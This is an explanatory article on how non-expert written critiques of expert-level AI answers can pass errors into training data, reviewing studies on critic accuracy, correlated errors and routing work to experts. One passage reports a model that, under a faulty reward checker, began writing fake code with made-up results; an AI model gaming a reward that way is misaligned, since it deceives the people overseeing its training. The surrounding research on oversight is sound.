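# When non-expert critiques of expert-level work transmit errors into training

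## What a critique is and how it becomes training data

Large language models, which generate text and computer code, owe much of their usefulness to training on human judgements of their answers. One form of judgement is the critique, a written comment on what is wrong with an answer and often how to fix it. Developers pay people to write critiques, use them to improve the answers, and train the model on the improved versions. The method depends on the critiques being right. A critic who lacks the specialist knowledge needed to judge an answer may report a fault that is not there, overlook the real one, or dwell on style. The mistake can then pass into the revised answer, and from there into the model.

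Most critiques have two parts, a verdict on whether the answer is right or wrong and a diagnosis of where the fault lies and why. In *HelpSteer3*, NVIDIA's collection of critiques of some 80,000 model answers, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had critics write two to ten sentences, opening with a set phrase that graded the answer's helpfulness and then explaining the grade. In *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) asked hired annotators for one to four sentences on what was wrong with a faulty program and how to fix it. Their instructions included an example of a bad critique, which stated the fix without describing the fault.

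### From answer to training example

One of the programs that Chen and colleagues print is small enough to follow through the whole process. The task is to add up the three lowest positive numbers in a list. The model wrote:

```python
def sum_three_smallest_nums(lst):
    lst.sort()
    return sum(lst[:3])
```

The second line sorts the list from lowest to highest, and `lst[:3]` takes the first three entries. The program doesn't remove zero or the negative numbers, so for the list −8, 0, 4, 7, 10, 20 it returns −4 instead of the right answer, 21.

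Such a program becomes training data in five steps:

1. A model answers a task, here by writing the program.
2. A person reads the answer and writes a critique.
3. A refiner, usually a second model, receives the task, the answer and the critique, and writes a revised answer, the refinement.
4. A filter keeps or drops the refinement.
5. The developer trains the original model to produce the kept refinement when it receives the task alone.

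The last step does not use the critique itself, so a mistake in the critique reaches the model only through the refinement. This makes the filter that selects refinements important. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, described an early version of the loop for summaries of Reddit posts. They wrote critiques of 100 summaries, had a model produce 20 refinements of each summary, and kept the refinement closest in meaning to the critique, as measured by a text-comparison model. This filter offers no protection against a mistaken critic, since it favours whichever refinement most resembles the critique. Chen and colleagues, who call their version for code imitation learning from language feedback, filtered refinements with unit tests, which are short automatic trials that run the program on known inputs and compare the results with known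 answers. Unit tests are a checker, meaning a test that does not depend on the critic.

Developers vary the steps. For *HelpSteer3*, people from a different pool than the critics did the revising. Some methods leave the critique in the training example, so the model learns to turn a critique into a correction. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of training with written feedback, that a model trained this way may learn to follow any critique, even an incorrect one.

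### Four critiques of one program

Suppose four critics read the program. The table shows what each critic writes, the change a compliant refiner makes, and what the changed program returns for two lists. List A, the example that came with the task, is 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 7, and its right answer is 37. List B is the mixed list above, and its right answer is 21.

| Kind | Critique | Revision | List A | List B |
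|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | "The code adds the three lowest numbers of any sign. Remove zero and the negatives first." | Adds `lst = [x for x in lst if x > 0]` before the sort | 37 | 21 |
| False alarm | "`lst[:3]` takes four numbers, because Python counts from zero. Use `lst[:2]`." | Replaces `lst[:3]` with `lst[:2]` | 17 | −8 |
| Wrong diagnosis, right verdict | "The total is wrong when the list has negatives, because they sort into the wrong place. Ignore the sign when sorting." | Replaces `lst.sort()` with `lst.sort(key=abs)` | 37 | 11 |
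| Shallow | "`lst` is a poor name and there are no comments. Rename it and say what the function does." | Renames `lst` to `numbers` and adds the comment "sums the three lowest positive numbers" | 37 | −4 |

A false alarm reports a failure that never happens. Here, `lst[:3]` correctly takes three numbers. A wrong diagnosis starts from a real failure but blames the wrong line. Because this program is faulty, even the false alarm is right that the program fails. The same comment on the repaired program would turn a working answer into a broken one. The false alarm and the shallow critique also each contain a missed error, since neither mentions the negative numbers.

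List A has no negative numbers, so the original program also passes when tested on it. A checker that ran only that example would accept three of the four refinements, including two wrong ones. The refinement based on the wrong diagnosis is the hardest to catch because it partly repairs the program. On the list −50, 4, 7, 10, it returns the right answer, 21, because −50 now sorts to the end, so even a test that includes a negative number can miss the error.

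The shallow critique leaves the fault in place and adds a comment that misdescribes the program, which now looks more finished. Instructions sometimes encourage such remarks. The *HelpSteer3* guidelines encouraged people who critiqued code to say whether it had enough comments and followed good practice. The programs grew by about a third in editing, or 782 characters on average. Wang and colleagues attribute the growth to added comments and explanation, or to code for cases that the original had not handled, so some of it may be real repair.

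Chen and colleagues tested InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, as a critic alongside people, and most of these faults appear in the examples they print from it. One critique missed the error in a broken program and described the function as working as intended. Another called a program inefficient, when the problem was that it gave wrong results. A third recommended that a program count the lists in its input instead of the items, but the program already counted the lists. The human critiques are much better, but the team kept only those it had verified as correct, so the comparison doesn't show how often human critiques are wrong.

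Schemes for grading critiques can overlook one kind of critique error, the false alarm. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) list the key points that a critique of a given answer should raise, and have a model mark each point as matched, missing or incorrect. These marks capture missed errors and misdescribed faults, but not false alarms about something that isn't on the list.

### What a critique carries that a rating does not

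Most human feedback in AI training has been simpler than a written critique, either a score or a choice between two answers. If the first three critics in the table had only given the program a thumbs-down, all three would have made the same correct judgement. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, say such a judgement carries a single bit of information, whereas written feedback can locate an error, name a broken requirement or suggest a fix. Some feedback falls between these. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) distinguishes a bare statement that the solution is incorrect, the same statement with the right answer attached, and a step-by-step assessment.

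A critique's extra content is useful when it is good. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained one scoring model on an expert's full written assessments of short stories and another on the expert's scores alone. When they used each scorer to train a story-writing model, the scorer trained on scores alone diverged from the expert's judgement sooner. The "expert" was an AI model far stronger than the one being trained, so the result supports using good critiques but doesn't show what poor ones do.

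Because a critique contains more than a rating, it also leaves more room for error. A mistaken rater can only give the opposite rating, but a mistaken critic can tell the refiner to make any change to any line of the program, and the refiner will often make it.

A critic can reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, had models choose the better of two answers and give reasons, then compared those reasons with human critiques of the same answers. In 20 to 30% of the cases where a model chose correctly, its critique was factually wrong or focused on trivial points while missing the main fault. A guess between two options is right half the time. Correct results with bad reasoning were rare in mathematics problems, where the answer could be almost anything. Another model compared the critiques, so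 one could have been marked as flawed because the human critic had missed something. Still, anyone who audits critics by their verdicts alone will accept many wrong diagnoses.

Critiques have two other uses in training. Developers train models to write critiques, as OpenAI did for code and as Li and colleagues do from a small set of human examples. They also use critiques to guide reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Song and colleagues, for example, let a model revise its answer after a critique, then train it to give the better answer on the first attempt.

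### Experts and lay critics

The summing program is deliberately simple, so that the reader can see its fault and judge the four critiques. Seeing the faults in expert-level work takes specialist knowledge. Someone without that knowledge would find four such critiques about equally plausible, and that person may be the one running the process.

Expertise here is relative to the task. An expert critic has working knowledge of the specific subject of an answer, and a lay critic lacks it, however skilled in other fields. A good programmer can therefore be a lay critic of code that uses an unfamiliar library. Another program from Chen and colleagues' data shows how narrow the gap between expert and lay critics can be. The program should return the angle of a complex number, which has a real and an imaginary part. The task supplies the parts as `0` and `1j`, where `j` is Python's sign for the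 imaginary unit, and the program joins them with `complex(a, b)`. This looks right because `complex` normally takes a real part and an imaginary part. But the second value is already imaginary, so Python multiplies it by the imaginary unit again and gets −1. The program returns an angle of about 3.14 instead of about 1.57. Someone who has built websites in Python for twenty years could miss the error. The annotator caught it and told the refiner to replace the comma with a plus sign.

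Recruitment is rarely that specific. For the science and coding parts of *HelpSteer3*, critics needed qualifications such as an undergraduate degree in a related field or experience in software engineering. They could search online but not consult a language model. Requirements like these exclude people who cannot program, but they don't ensure that code using a particular library goes to a critic who has used that library.

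### Random errors and shared errors

Critics' mistakes can also be either random or shared. Random errors vary from critic to critic. One misreads `lst[:3]`, and another skips the word "positive" at the end of a long shift. Shared errors are made by the whole pool. Suppose a firm recruits all its critics in France, where schools count zero as a positive number. They might all tell the refiner to remove the negatives and keep zero, and the program would return 11 for list B. *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* gives an everyday example. Most people believe that Los Angeles lies west of Reno, but it lies to the east, and polling more people would not correct the error.

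For numerical scores, *Decision System Engineering* (2026) works out how little a larger panel helps. Let each of *k* judges have a bias that varies from judge to judge with variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between the biases of any two judges. The variance of the panel's average bias is then

$$\sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right].$$

If the biases are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), the variance shrinks in proportion to 1/*k*. If they are positively correlated, the variance never falls below ρσ², no matter how many judges are on the panel, and averaging does not reduce any bias they all share. Averaging twelve judges with ρ = 0.9 removes about as much bias as averaging 1.1 independent ones. Random noise falls to 0.29 of a single judge's, so the panel is much more consistent than one judge but almost as biased.

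Training on many examples acts somewhat like averaging. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) compared models trained on sets of labels with equal error rates but different patterns of error. When the errors were random, the trained model became more accurate than its labels, but when they followed a simple rule, such as mislabelling the longest questions, the model soon learned the rule. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) reports a weaker effect in small models trained on mathematics texts that give one correct and one wrong solution to each problem. The largest model in his main comparison gave the correct solution 59% of the probability when the errors were random, and showed no preference when they followed a consistent false rule.

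In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model on arithmetic with a deliberately faulty checker. Random reward errors only slowed learning, as did consistently rejecting certain correct answers. Consistently rewarding certain wrong answers did lasting damage, and the initial error rate did not predict how much. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model stalled below its normal level. When the word was "python", the model began writing fake code with made-up results, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. These experiments concern labels, training text and rewards. Applying their results to critiques is an inference, but a natural one, because a pool of critics that keeps making the same mistake will keep producing refinements with the same fault.

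Agreement between critics is a common safeguard, but it only protects against random errors. For *HelpSteer3*, Wang and colleagues assigned three to five critics to each task and kept the three whose overall ratings agreed most. They had noticed that outliers tended to be mistaken, such as a critic who finds an answer only slightly helpful when four others find it perfect. If one expert and four lay critics rated an answer with a hidden fault, their ratings would show the same pattern, and the rule would discard the only critique that identified the fault.

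## What experts and lay critics catch, miss and get wrong

Discarding the critic who disagrees with the rest does harm only if that critic is sometimes right. Whether experts are better critics than non-experts depends on what one measures. Critique recall is the share of an answer's real faults that a critic names. Critique precision is the share of the critic's claimed faults that are real. If an answer has four faults and a critic lists five, two of them real, recall is 50% and precision is 40%. A critic can raise recall by listing everything suspicious, or keep precision high by writing very little. A critique can also be accurate but shallow, or name a real fault and propose a fix that fails.

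### OpenAI's code reviewers

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed record of paid critics at work. It compares human code reviewers with CriticGPT, a relative of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to write critiques. The reviewers were contractors from the pool that supplied training data for ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. They could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline tasks, but declined only 4%.

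The team needed programs with known faults to measure what reviewers missed, so it paid contractors to add subtle bugs to ChatGPT's programs and describe each bug as if they had found it in review. The contractors also checked that an AI critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts, which made the bugs harder for people to find too. A second set of programs contained mistakes that ChatGPT had made on its own and an earlier rater had noticed. Contractors then graded four critiques of each program side by side, without knowing who or what had written them. They marked whether each critique identified the known bug, left out anything serious, included trivial complaints or reported problems that did not exist.

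The human critics caught far fewer of the planted bugs than CriticGPT did, and fewer than ordinary ChatGPT. Graders preferred the model critiques more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, and preferred CriticGPT's 63% of the time on ChatGPT's natural mistakes. Those models are long out of date, but the reasons the contractors did poorly are still relevant. McAleese and colleagues read the human critiques and named three causes, in order of importance: the contractors made too few comments, they sometimes lacked domain knowledge (of a particular Python library, for instance), and some bugs were very hard to spot. The team based this ranking on impression, not measurement. The first two causes also overlap, since a reviewer who has never used a library will have little to say about code that depends on it.

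One of the printed examples shows how specific the missing knowledge can be. The task is to open a file but refuse anything outside a folder named `/safedir`. ChatGPT's program checks whether the file's full path begins with `/safedir`, but a path into a different folder named `/safedir2` also begins that way. CriticGPT flagged this flaw and added that an attacker could use a symbolic link, a kind of shortcut, to get out of the safe folder. A programmer who has never had to secure a file system could easily approve the check. In the same critique, CriticGPT also listed as a problem that the program opens files only for reading, and the team concedes that it exaggerated such lesser points. The fix it recommended, a function called `commonpath`, compares paths folder by folder. This blocks `/safedir2` but not the symbolic link, because the function looks only at the text of the path.

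The human critics were more precise than the models, and their critiques contained many fewer nitpicks and invented bugs. The two results are connected because critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the planted bug, but also more likely to include a false one. The precision result is weakened by the fact that the graders came from the same pool as the critics, since a grader who doesn't know the library could mistake an invented bug for a real one. The graders agreed well on whether a critique named a known bug, but much less on whether it contained nitpicks or omitted something serious.

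The team also had contractors edit critiques drafted by CriticGPT. The contractors often deleted comments and less often added any, so they mostly improved precision. The edited critiques were much more complete than those of unaided contractors and about as complete as CriticGPT's own. Their rate of nitpicks and invented bugs fell between the two. At a given level of completeness, contractors working with CriticGPT made fewer spurious claims than the model alone.

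A further test used answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which were not code. CriticGPT wrote a critique of each. When it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of those cases marked the answer down substantially. When a second contractor re-rated answers that had been called flawless, without a critique, only 6% received similarly low ratings. CriticGPT also determined which answers were reviewed with a critique, so the difference doesn't measure how much a critique helps a reviewer. Some reviewers may also have accepted faults that were not there. Still, the original raters had evidently passed many answers that other people considered seriously flawed after reading a critique.

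Critiques from an early model made no significant difference when contractors judged solutions to hard programming-contest problems, because the model could not find the bugs either. The contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions passed the tests, without running the code. McAleese and colleagues were sure that some people could outperform the models, but they tested OpenAI's contractors, not specialists. Evidence on what expertise adds comes mostly from other kinds of work.

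### Substance and surface

Experts and lay critics write about different things. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired one to three specialists in each of seven fields, including biology, economics and law. The specialists compared pairs of long answers, chose the better one and wrote a paragraph explaining why, which took 15 to 30 minutes. The team analysed 50 of these explanations alongside 50 from crowdworkers who had judged answers by WebGPT, an early OpenAI model that searched the web. Factual accuracy came up in 36 of the experts' explanations and 20 of the crowdworkers'. Completeness was a deciding factor for experts in 12 explanations and for crowdworkers in 6. Crowdworkers more often based their choice on conciseness or specific details. Both groups cared equally about whether an answer was easy to follow.

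The comparison is loose because the two groups judged different questions, and the crowdworkers' explanations were optional and about a third as long. Longer explanations have room for more points, which could account for some of the gap in accuracy and completeness, but not for the crowdworkers' greater interest in conciseness. Xu and colleagues also did not verify that the faults the experts named were real. Still, the examples show what specialist knowledge contributes. One expert rejected an answer because it said blood thinners break up clots, which they cannot do. Another compared two explanations of why people go bald on top first and noted that both left out genetics. An omission like that is especially hard for a lay critic to catch, since every sentence in the answer may be true.

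*LexPilot* (2026) reports that eight law students and eight students of other subjects each read the facts of real civil cases for two minutes, then described them from memory as if consulting a legal assistant. The two groups' descriptions were similar in length, but the law students included 86.6% of the details that experts considered central to the dispute, while the others included 68.1%. The experiment didn't test critiques, but a critic who doesn't recognise the decisive fact in a case is unlikely to object when an answer ignores it.

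In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), 28 writers, nearly all from master's programmes in creative writing, and 131 college-educated lay judges compared human and AI imitations of well-known authors. Both groups had to support their choices with two to five sentences that referred to the text. The lay judges wrote mainly about flow, organisation and clarity. They reported that a passage was easier to follow or had moved them, but did not examine how. The writers discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax.

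The writers and lay judges differed less consistently in their verdicts than in their reasons. When the AI models worked from a prompt with sample passages, the writers preferred the human text in 82.7% of cases, while the lay judges favoured the AI text. After the researchers trained a model on each author's complete works, both groups preferred the AI text, the writers 62% of the time.

Literary quality has no answer key, so a lay preference isn't a mistake in the way a misread line of code is, but researchers can still measure how much readers agree. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports judgements from 28 trained readers and 516 general ones. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the trained readers' agreement on writing quality was 0.41 and the general readers' was 0.08. Although the general readers' individual choices varied almost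 at random, as a group they mildly preferred text from prompted AI models, choosing it in 50 to 62% of trials, depending on the model.

An older experiment shows more clearly that critics can agree on a verdict but differ in their diagnosis. *Commenting on Writing* (Cho, Schunn and Charney, 2006) describes how Summer Smith asked six engineering lecturers and six teachers of technical writing to think aloud about four engineering proposals. The two groups ranked the proposals identically, but the engineers often judged whether the claims were valid, while the writing teachers talked about whether the text suited its readers. Either group could have supplied the rankings, but a refiner working from the comments would have tried to fix the engineering or the presentation, depending on which group wrote them.

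For health advice, there is less evidence about lay critics than about experts. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compared answers from two OpenAI models to 25 questions in their own field and explained their choices. They readily flagged inaccuracies. One dietitian objected to a misleading statement about the risk from carbohydrates, and a psychologist called an answer harmful because it suggested a diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4, acting as a judge, often missed such faults and favored detail.

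Ten lay users per field then chose between the same answers. They agreed with GPT-4 80% of the time, compared with 64% for the dietitians and 60% for the psychologists. The lay users may therefore have overlooked what GPT-4 overlooked, but nobody can tell because they gave no reasons for their choices. These figures also don't show how often the lay users disagreed with the experts. With two options per question, lay users and dietitians could have agreed anywhere from 44 to 84% of the time.

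Medicine shows a similar contrast, again without written critiques. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, had five physicians and ten lay people rate three leading models' replies to 30 medical questions from an online forum. The physicians' ratings clearly separated the models, while the lay people rated all three favourably and about the same. But the physicians scored qualities such as accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while the lay people scored ease of understanding, trustworthiness and whether they could act on the advice. For one model, ChatGPT-5, lay people tended to find the replies harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete. A lay critic asked to improve such a reply might well recommend cutting material that a doctor would keep.

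### False alarms on correct work

Studies that compare experts with lay people seldom measure precision, which would require someone to check every complaint. Translation provides indirect evidence. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators mark each error in ten translations of the same news texts and label it by type and severity. They compared the results with overall scores that crowdworkers and other professionals gave on a scale of 0 to 6.

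Linguists had made one of the ten German translations by rewording an existing human translation as much as they could while keeping the meaning. The professionals ranked it third, behind two other human translations and ahead of every machine translation, but the crowdworkers ranked it fifth, behind two of the machine translations. An earlier official evaluation by a mixture of researchers and translators had ranked it last. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowdworkers favour literal translations, which are easier to check against the original.

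This resembles a false alarm, in that the raters marked down correct work because it did not look the way they expected. The mistake is also likely to be a shared error. In technical fields, a sound but unconventional proof or an unfamiliar drug regimen could be marked down in the same way. But the crowdworkers gave only scores, and they might have judged differently if asked for critiques. The team suggests that having to mark the exact words in error helps keep raters from penalising a translation merely for being free.

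The crowdworkers also distinguished much less between good and bad translations. Their average scores for the ten German translations ranged only from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' averages on the same scale ranged from 3.32 to 5.16. Each sentence got three ratings from professionals and only one from the crowd, which affects noise but doesn't explain why the crowd's averages were so uniformly high.

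Lay raters thus pass flawed work that reads well and mark down good work that reads strangely. Something similar may happen in scientific peer review. *ReviewFlow* (2024) cites earlier research in which junior reviewers gave slightly harsher scores for clarity than experienced ones. The junior reviewers may have blamed the text for difficulty caused by their own lack of background, or they may have been right that the papers were unclear.

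### Whether the proposed fix is any use

A refiner acts most readily on specific instructions, and experts can give many more of these than novices. Cho and colleagues had undergraduates review one another's research papers, 28 in all, and had a psychology instructor with a doctorate review the same papers. The instructor made about three times as many specific suggestions for change as the students did, and the gap was widest for suggestions about the quality of the argument. More of the students' suggestions were about how smoothly the prose read, and they wrote almost 70% more praise. Graduate students in a separate course criticised the most but offered few specific suggestions, perhaps because they could see that something was wrong but didn't know how to fix it.

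The undergraduates who received the comments nevertheless rated the instructor's and their classmates' about equally helpful. These ratings are weak evidence of the comments' quality. In a larger class, reviews with specific suggestions or praise were rated more helpful, while criticism of a paper's argument or ideas without a suggested remedy was rated less helpful. The ratings also determined half of each student's grade for reviewing, which gave students a reason to be kind. Cho and colleagues did not check whether the suggestions were correct, and they tested only one expert, so the threefold difference may partly reflect her personal style.

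Translation researchers have measured repair more directly, by asking people to correct a text themselves. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) describes a study by Castilho and colleagues in which crowdworkers rated machine translations higher than professionals did and changed very little when editing them, across all 11 languages. Castilho and colleagues argue that people without training in translation miss subtle differences and tend to accept a sentence as it stands when it is hard to repair. If lay critics of technical answers behave the same way, an answer may need fixes even when they suggest none.

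### Where the gap narrows or reverses

Some comparisons favour novices. *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences* (2020) reports that newly recruited reviewers did as well as the usual ones on the measures tested, and sometimes better. At NeurIPS 2020, a major machine-learning conference, people reviewing for a large conference for the first time also appeared to write better reviews than more experienced reviewers, possibly because people put more effort into their first reviews and lose interest later. Instruction may also help. *ReviewFlow* reports that more novice reviews exceeded expectations when the novices were guided through the stages of reviewing.

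These results are unusually relevant because they concern written critiques of expert-level work. But the novices were new to reviewing, not to the field, and many would have been expert critics of the papers they read. The experiment shows that seniority is a poor substitute for knowledge of the subject combined with effort. It also comes with a warning that novices can't entirely replace experienced reviewers.

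Students without that knowledge have done well in groups. In another study, summarised by Cho and colleagues, undergraduates revised their drafts after comments from either one subject expert or several classmates, and the classmates' comments seemed to improve the drafts more. Essays written for other students suit this kind of feedback, because classmates are the intended readers and can tell when they don't follow the text. Their confusion would not establish whether the essay used the right statistical test, however many of them reported it.

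Part of what looks like expertise may be diligence. *LongEval* (2023) planted errors in summaries of stories and asked people whether each summary contained one. Amazon Mechanical Turk workers with good approval records were right 62% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Freelancers with professional writing experience were right 90% of the time. On the same 0-to-1 scale as before, agreement was 0.15 among the Mechanical Turk workers and 0.71 among the freelancers. Finding a contradiction in a story takes no scientific training, so care and skill in reading must explain most of the difference.

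Working conditions also affect annotators' work. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) followed two groups at IBM for about a year as they wrote and corrected conversations with an AI assistant. Annotators who dealt directly with the researchers produced better work than an outside group who communicated through an intermediary, but they produced less of it and it was less varied. The first group was also paid by the hour and the second by the task. Any comparison between well-paid specialists and an anonymous crowd is likely to mix the effects of working conditions with those of knowledge.

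Experts also overlook errors that a careful novice would find. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes ten specialists testing a system that answers questions about scholarly papers. All ten compared its answers with the papers. One noticed that the system failed to treat two states as mutually exclusive, an error most outsiders would have missed. But only one of the ten set out to check the citations, which a patient non-expert could have done with a library catalogue. The others found incorrect citations by accident. The baldness expert in the study by Xu and colleagues had a similar lapse. The expert preferred an answer that gave less sun on the sides of the head as a second cause, and counted this doubtful explanation in the answer's favour.

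Even a thorough expert's list of faults is incomplete. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), a human evaluator identified four errors in how research papers on microbes and cancer presented their results. The AI models found only one of these, a miscalculated percentage, but three of the models found between one and three errors that the evaluator had missed. When several experts listed the limitations of a paper, their lists generally differed and complemented one another. If one expert's list is the standard, a correct criticism that is not on it counts as a false alarm.

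Experts also disagree about verdicts. The specialists Xu and colleagues hired had an agreement of 0.40 in economics and 0.65 in history, and the dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time. The strictest professional translator working from Chinese gave nearly twice as many penalty points for inaccuracy as the most lenient. Xu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how experts weigh different qualities, such as completeness against clarity, and do not regard it as a failure by either side. That explanation fits disagreements about which of two answers is better more than disagreements about whether a particular line is wrong.

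### Whether web search makes up for missing knowledge

A search engine does not always make up for a lay critic's lack of expertise. *GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023) has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists. Each has four options, so guessing would score 25% on average. People who held or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards. People with comparable training in other fields answered 34% correctly, even with free use of the web and an average of more than half an hour per question.

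These intelligent, highly educated people made a real effort, but they lacked the background to know what to search for and to recognise the answer when they found it. The result has limits because the question writers deliberately made their questions resistant to searching, while many faults in ordinary technical answers are easier to look up. Criticising an answer is also a different task from choosing one, because a critic starts with a worked solution, which contains individual claims to check but may also be persuasive and wrong. Experts scored 65%, so a specialist's verdict would often have been wrong too.

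Search helps more with claims that someone has already written about. In *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021), crowdworkers judged statements about COVID-19, chose a web page as evidence and wrote a justification. Just over half of the justifications contained text copied from the chosen page, and in those cases the workers less often rated a statement as less true than it was. For a critic of AI answers, that would correspond to fewer false alarms. The workers who quoted may have been more careful anyway, so this doesn't show that requiring quotation would have the same effect.

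Rosenthal and colleagues mention another encouraging case, in which crowdworkers without much expertise completed design tasks by finding and using material that experts had made. The WebGPT crowdworkers also had source documents, and they generally judged accuracy by checking whether a document supported a statement. Xu and colleagues point out that this check covers only part of an answer. A lay critic can compare what the answer says with a document, but may not realise that the document is outdated or that the answer omits the most important consideration.

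### The studies side by side

Several of these studies collected written comments from experts and novices, but none scored expert and lay critiques of the same technical answers against a list of known faults. The table shows what each measured.

| Study | Who judged | What they judged | Standard of comparison | Written critiques or ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese and colleagues | Contractors with a median of five years of Python; AI critics | Programs | Planted and previously detected bugs | Written critiques; no separate expert group |
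| Xu and colleagues | Specialists in seven fields; crowdworkers | Long answers, with different questions for each group | None; the team counted the reasons given | Written reasons from both |
| Cho and colleagues | One psychology instructor; undergraduates | The same student papers | Type of comment; writers' helpfulness ratings | Written critiques from both |
| *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences* | Novice and regular reviewers | Scientific papers | Review quality and other measures | Written critiques from both |
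| Chakrabarty and Dhillon | 28 trained writers; 131 lay judges | Literary excerpts | None | Written reasons from both |
| *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* | 28 trained readers; 516 general readers | Literary excerpts | None | Preferences only |
| *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* | Dietitians and psychologists; lay users | The same health answers | Agreement with GPT-4 | Written reasons from experts; preferences from lay users |
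| Freitag and colleagues | Professional translators; crowdworkers | The same translations | Errors marked by professionals | Marked errors from professionals; ratings from the crowd |
| Afolabi and colleagues | Five physicians; ten lay people | The same medical replies | None; each group used different scales | Ratings only |
| *LongEval* | Professional writers; crowdworkers | Summaries | Planted errors | Verdicts only |
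| *LexPilot* | Law students; other students | Facts of civil cases | Details chosen by experts | Neither; participants described the cases |
| Rein and colleagues | Specialists; people with doctoral training in other fields | Science questions | Known answers | Chosen answers only |

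## Deciding who should critique which work

The comparisons of experts and lay critics give no general rule for when a lay critic is good enough, so a developer has to decide task by task. The natural order is to work out what knowledge an answer requires, test whether the available critics have it, and only then assign the work.

### Sorting tasks and testing critics

Labels such as "coding" or "medicine" are too broad for matching work to critics. The program that returned the wrong angle for a complex number would go into a Python queue, where many good programmers would miss the error. It is better to label work by what a critic must know to notice a likely error, such as how `complex` treats its second argument.

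The person sorting the tasks may not know this either, but asking the critics is easy and can help. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026) had finance professionals judge AI-written business briefs for Microsoft and asked them whether each question applied to their own jobs. In the final survey, they answered no 29% of the time, although they all had a background in business or finance.

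Critics' ratings of their own knowledge are a poor substitute for a test. In the IBM study, Rosenthal and colleagues asked annotators to rate their understanding of the technology behind the AI assistant they worked with, and to put the steps of their job in order. All seven in-house annotators got the order right, though none rated their understanding as expert. Some outside annotators who rated themselves proficient got it wrong. Practice didn't guarantee a right answer either. Of the ten outside annotators who had written more than 100 conversations, three got the order wrong.

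A more direct test asks candidates to critique a few answers from the relevant subject whose faults the developer already knows. It should include some correct answers, or a candidate who objects to everything will pass. The developer also needs access to the candidates to run the test. Rosenthal and colleagues reached their outside group only through an annotation company, and could not use a qualifying test to select its members.

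Once the developer knows what a task needs and what the critics know, there are four main choices.

| Choice | When it makes sense | Cost | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route the task to an expert | Only a specialist would see the likely faults | Higher pay, delay and the work of matching | Brief or purely stylistic critiques; missed errors in the expert's own field |
| Split the task | A lay critic can check some parts, such as arithmetic or citations | Two critics, and someone to combine their comments | Nobody covers the specialist part; the two critiques conflict |
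| Assist a lay critic | The same faults recur, and an expert can describe them in advance | An expert's time to write guidance and give feedback | Critiques repeat the guidance and miss everything else |
| Allow a skip | The task lies outside every available critic's knowledge | Fewer usable answers, mostly in difficult subjects | Almost nobody skips, or skipped tasks pile up |

### Routing work to experts

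A simulation gives some idea of how much good matching could achieve. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, trained software agents to balance a pole on a cart and to make a simulated figure walk. Four artificial teachers compared pairs of attempts and picked the better one. Each teacher was reliable in some situations and not in others. If two attempts have true scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the probability that a teacher prefers the first is

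$$P = \frac{e^{\beta r_1}}{e^{\beta r_1}+e^{\beta r_2}},$$

where β is the teacher's expertise on that particular comparison. Suppose the first attempt is better by three points. A teacher with β = 1 prefers it 95% of the time, and a teacher with β = 0.1 only 57% of the time, little better than a coin toss.

When the program picked teachers at random, the average final score was 396 for the pole and 259 for walking. When it always picked the teacher with the highest β, the averages were 756 and 890. The walking result is more reliable, because the pole scores varied widely over only five runs.

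Some comparisons weren't fully within any teacher's field, so even the best available teacher was unreliable. Real tasks will include similar cases, such as a question about the tax treatment of a medical device. Routing can solve these only if the developer finds a new critic or divides the question.

The simulation probably overstates the benefit of routing, because the program knew every teacher's β. Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge that nobody has this information about people. But the simulation also understates the harm of choosing the wrong teacher, because its teachers at worst guess at random, while lay critics who share a misconception can do worse than that. The simulated teachers also gave preferences, not written critiques.

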